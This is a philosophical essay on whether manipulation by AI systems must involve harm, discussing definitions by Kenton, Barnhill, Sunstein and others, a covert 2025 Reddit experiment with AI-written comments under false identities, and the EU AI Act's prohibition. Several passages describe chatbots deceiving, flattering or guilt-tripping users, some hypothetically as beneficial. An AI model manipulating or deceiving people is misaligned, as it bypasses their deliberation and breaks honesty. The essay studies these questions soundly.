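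Kenton and co-authors proposed a definition of manipulation by language agents, which are AI systems that act through text. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, the definition requires that the person's response benefit the system and that at least one of three other conditions hold: her deliberation is bypassed, her mental state is faulty, or she faces repercussions. Carroll and colleagues call all three conditions notions of harm, but someone whose deliberation is bypassed may still benefit, like the heart patient. The repercussions seem to be bad consequences she would face for refusing, as in the pressure accounts. If so, she may avoid them by giving in. Kenton and co-authors acknowledge that their definition is broad enough to include a harmless story that plays on its readers' emotions.

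Felicia Ackerman doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. Barnhill reports Ackerman's list of 16 conditions that, in various combinations, can make an act manipulative. The list includes deviousness, ulterior motives and an aim to benefit the manipulator, but not making the target worse off.

### Barnhill's appeal to self-interest

Barnhill does give the person's interests a limited role. She starts from Noggle's account but objects that it counts too much as manipulation. In one fictional example, an adviser tells a president that decisions which look tough, including invading a country, will get him re-elected. The president wants to be re-elected, so he makes them. Invading a country for that reason is far too selfish, so the adviser has made the president fall short of an ideal. Yet the adviser has only given him information and advice, which doesn't seem manipulative.

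Barnhill rejects the obvious repair, which is to add that manipulation must lead someone to act against her best interests, because it implies that the nurse did not manipulate her patient. The added condition does give the right answer about the president, since his decisions are good for him.

She solves this by looking at the kind of failing involved instead of the result. On her account, manipulation makes someone fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in the person's self-interest, or likely aren't in the present context. Giving in to flirtation is a weakness that usually works against people's interests, so the nurse's trick counts as manipulation even though it happened to help. The president's case doesn't count because being too self-interested usually benefits the person.

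The reference to context covers cases where a normally useful trait is likely to do harm. Suppose the adviser is secretly working for the president's opponent. He reminds the president of a grudge, knowing it will show in a debate and lose the president votes. Acting on a cold, controlled grudge might normally serve the president well, but here it is likely to hurt him, so the adviser manipulates him by appealing to the grudge.

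Barnhill's account fits many cases in which someone is manipulated without being harmed. It also explains why we associate manipulation with harm, since people who respond to flattery and guilt trips usually end up worse off. But "not in her self-interest" needs a baseline as much as "worse off" does. Flattery from a companion chatbot might typically leave lonely users happier than they would be with nobody to talk to, but less happy than honest conversation would make them. We would have to choose between these baselines to know whether the weakness that flattery exploits is typically bad for them.

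We would also have to decide which cases to include to work out what is typical. A health chatbot could use guilt only to get patients to take medicine they need. Giving in to guilt would typically benefit its users, although it might typically harm people in general. Barnhill's treatment of the nurse suggests we should look at people in general, since otherwise a nurse who flirted only with patients who needed their medicine would never count as manipulating anyone.

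### Nudges and the argument from welfare

A nudge steers people towards a choice without forcing them or removing options. For example, a surgeon who thinks an operation is best for a patient may say that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that fewer would agree if he said that 10% die. If he is right, the wording benefits the patient. Philosophers disagree about whether it also manipulates the patient.

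Defenders point out that the surgeon has to phrase the figure somehow and the savings assistant has to list some fund first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people. That doesn't make it acceptable for him to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. If the assistant lists the cheapest fund first because most customers pick whatever is at the top, we still need a reason why that is acceptable. The reason might be that it helps them, or that the assistant also tells them how it ordered the list.

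Cass Sunstein has argued that manipulative nudges can sometimes be justified. In 2025 he also proposed a right against manipulation. These positions are compatible if the case for the right is partly about welfare. Sunstein argues that people usually know more about their own situation than a manipulator does, and that the manipulator often has interests of his own. Manipulation will therefore tend to make people worse off, even if some of it helps.

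This is a good argument for a general rule, because we can rarely trust a company to manipulate people only when it is good for them. It is less helpful for judging a particular act. If the nurse knew the medical facts better than her patient and had nothing to gain, the argument gives us little reason to object to what she did.

### Is process harm really harm?

Akbulut and colleagues find process harm in all manipulation because it doesn't respect a person's ability to deliberate for herself. This harm is only pro tanto, so she can suffer it and still be better off on balance. In these terms, the nurse caused process harm without outcome harm, and the honest assistant whose customer lost money did the reverse. (They deliberately leave aside the question of when rational persuasion harms people.)

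Akbulut and colleagues have practical reasons for measuring both manipulative tactics and their outcomes. Before releasing a system, a company can observe what the system does more reliably than it can predict what will happen to users. Counting tactics would also help predict bad outcomes if the tactics regularly led to them, but the DeepMind results gave little support for this. The researchers also think an attempt at manipulation can harm someone even if it fails.

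That last claim is hard to fit into the comparative account. Suppose the companion chatbot tries a guilt trip, and the user doesn't notice and cancels anyway. Her life goes as it would have without the attempt, so the attempt didn't harm her. We could say that it wronged her. People can wrong each other without doing harm, as when someone secretly reads a friend's diary and never tells anyone. Noggle connects his account of manipulation to an ethic of treating people as ends in themselves, and on that view we can object to the guilt trip even though she lost nothing.

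### The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit

A covert experiment that became public in 2025 shows how people can object to the way influence is exerted, whether or not it leaves anyone worse off. Researchers at the University of Zurich wanted to test AI persuasion on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, they posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models without telling the forum's members. Some comments used a false identity, such as that of a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor, and some relied on a model's guesses about the poster's age, gender and politics.

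The forum's moderators revealed the experiment that April. They complained that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent and had broken the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. According to the moderators, the university replied that the project had produced important insights and that risks such as trauma were minimal. The researchers later agreed not to publish the results.

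The moderators' complaint would stand even if the university was right about the risks. Members of the forum had asked people to change their minds, and some of them may have ended up with better-supported opinions. Without the experiment, other commenters might have persuaded them of the same things. A member who had confided in a supposed rape survivor could well have been upset to learn the truth, and this would be an ordinary harm. But she would have avoided that distress if the researchers had kept their secret. A test based only on distress would therefore imply that better concealment made the experiment less harmful, and the moderators surely did not think that.

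### Counting autonomy as part of well-being

A defender of the comparative account can say that autonomy, or making one's own decisions for one's own reasons, is part of what makes a life go well. On this view, members of the forum lost something when the researchers deceived them, even if they never found out. So did the heart patient, although he also gained.

Suppose a medication assistant gets a man to take his pills by making him feel guilty about his children. If it had said nothing, he would have skipped most of them. If it had honestly explained the risks, he would have taken about half. We can score his health and his autonomy separately and then add them, multiplying autonomy by a weight w:

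well-being = health + w × autonomy

The scores in this table are invented:

| | Health | Autonomy | Total if w = 1 | Total if w = 2 | Total if w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Honest explanation | 50 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Guilt trip | 60 | 4 | 64 | 68 | 76 |

The guilt trip benefits him on either comparison with a weight of 1 and harms him on either with a weight of 4. With a weight of 2, it leaves him 8 better off than silence would and 2 worse off than an honest explanation would. Including autonomy therefore lets us say that the guilt trip harmed him in one respect, but we need a weight and a baseline to say whether it harmed him overall.

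We have no obvious way to decide how much weight to give his loss of autonomy. We could ask him, but his answer might depend on whether we asked before or after the guilt trip. We also can't choose a weight high enough to make all manipulation harmful overall. If flirting with a patient would get him to take medicine that saves his life, the benefit would outweigh the loss of autonomy at almost any finite weight. An infinite weight would imply that the patient is better off dying than being manipulated into taking the medicine.

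Counting lost autonomy as a harm also doesn't solve the preemption problem. When Acorn tricked Dana out of her savings, Birch was waiting to trick her in the same way. Her autonomy would have been just as low if Acorn had stayed silent, so the comparison still doesn't show that Acorn harmed her. If we object to what Acorn did because it deceived her, it doesn't matter what Birch would have done.

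Manipulation can also increase a person's autonomy later. A smoker who wants to quit but can't may have more control over his life after a chatbot tricks him into quitting. Over the next 20 years, the trick may increase his total autonomy as well as improve his health. Someone who still thinks the chatbot should not have tricked the smoker is probably objecting to how it treated him, which a total of his well-being doesn't measure.

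I think autonomy belongs in an account of well-being, because people care about running their own lives and a life that someone else secretly directed would be missing something. Including it makes the measure of harm more complete, but doesn't make it a test for manipulation.

### The prohibition in the EU's AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act uses both kinds of test. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

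1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to someone else.

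The second and third conditions concern the process, and the fourth concerns the outcome. So the prohibition wouldn't cover the heart patient's nurse, even if she were a chatbot, because she did no significant harm. It also wouldn't cover honest advice that lost a customer money, because the advice didn't manipulate the customer.

The Commission gives its own example of manipulation without significant harm. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, which causes them some discomfort and stress. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it. This judgement of overall harm implicitly compares quitting with continuing to smoke. The Commission also says that a system that uses subliminal techniques to teach a language doesn't manipulate people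 at all if it works transparently and they freely consent.

### "Would not have otherwise taken"

The third condition includes a counterfactual comparison of the person's decisions, not of how well off they are. The Commission describes the alternative in several ways. For manipulative techniques, it refers to what people would normally have decided without them. For deception, it refers to behaviour that would not have happened without exposure to the AI system or its deceptive content. Elsewhere, it contrasts manipulated decisions with those people might have made if fully aware of the influences on them.

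These resemble three different baselines: the same system behaving properly, no system, and a better-informed person. They will often give the same result. But if a rival bank would have sold the customer the same expensive fund, she would have bought it without the savings assistant, though not if the assistant had listed every fund. Whether the third condition is met might therefore depend on the baseline. Comparing with the same system without the technique seems the best reading, since the prohibition is about techniques, and a rival selling the same fund doesn't make them less manipulative.

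The rules on causation require a plausible link from the technique to the distorted behaviour and from there to the harm, but neither the distortion nor the harm has to have happened yet. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, as in EU consumer law, though they can look at particular individuals when a system tailors its messages closely. A regulator could therefore rely on an experiment showing that a technique makes bad decisions more likely, and wouldn't have to establish what a particular customer would have done without the assistant.

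The European Commission also asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took suitable measures to prevent it. Causes outside the company's control and knowledge, such as events in a user's personal life that make him depressed, don't count. The prohibition can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned manipulative tactics from its training data or from training that rewarded replies people rated highly.

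### How much harm is significant?

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission suggests considering how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. It also says that effects on individuals must be material and significant in each case. This could exclude the savings assistant, because a loss of $130 on a $10,000 investment is probably not significant for one customer, even if a million customers together lose $130 million.

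The prohibition may also miss changes in people's preferences. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticised a draft for covering only distorted behaviour. They argued that a system could escape the rule by changing what people want long before this affects what they do. The final text still refers to behaviour, but the Commission's reading partly meets the criticism, because its assessment of people's ability to decide includes interference with how they form opinions and beliefs. The Commission also accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, and gives the example of a companion app that makes its users emotionally dependent. Nora's feed would be harder to classify, because she is pleased with her new life and the authorities would have to decide whether to accept her opinion of it.

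The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the Act's prohibitions, on the grounds that violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is reasonable to require significant harm before imposing fines that large, but this doesn't imply that less harmful manipulation is acceptable. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from using designs that deceive or manipulate their users. A company whose chatbot used guilt to stop people cancelling a cheap subscription might therefore break consumer law without breaching the AI Act's prohibition.
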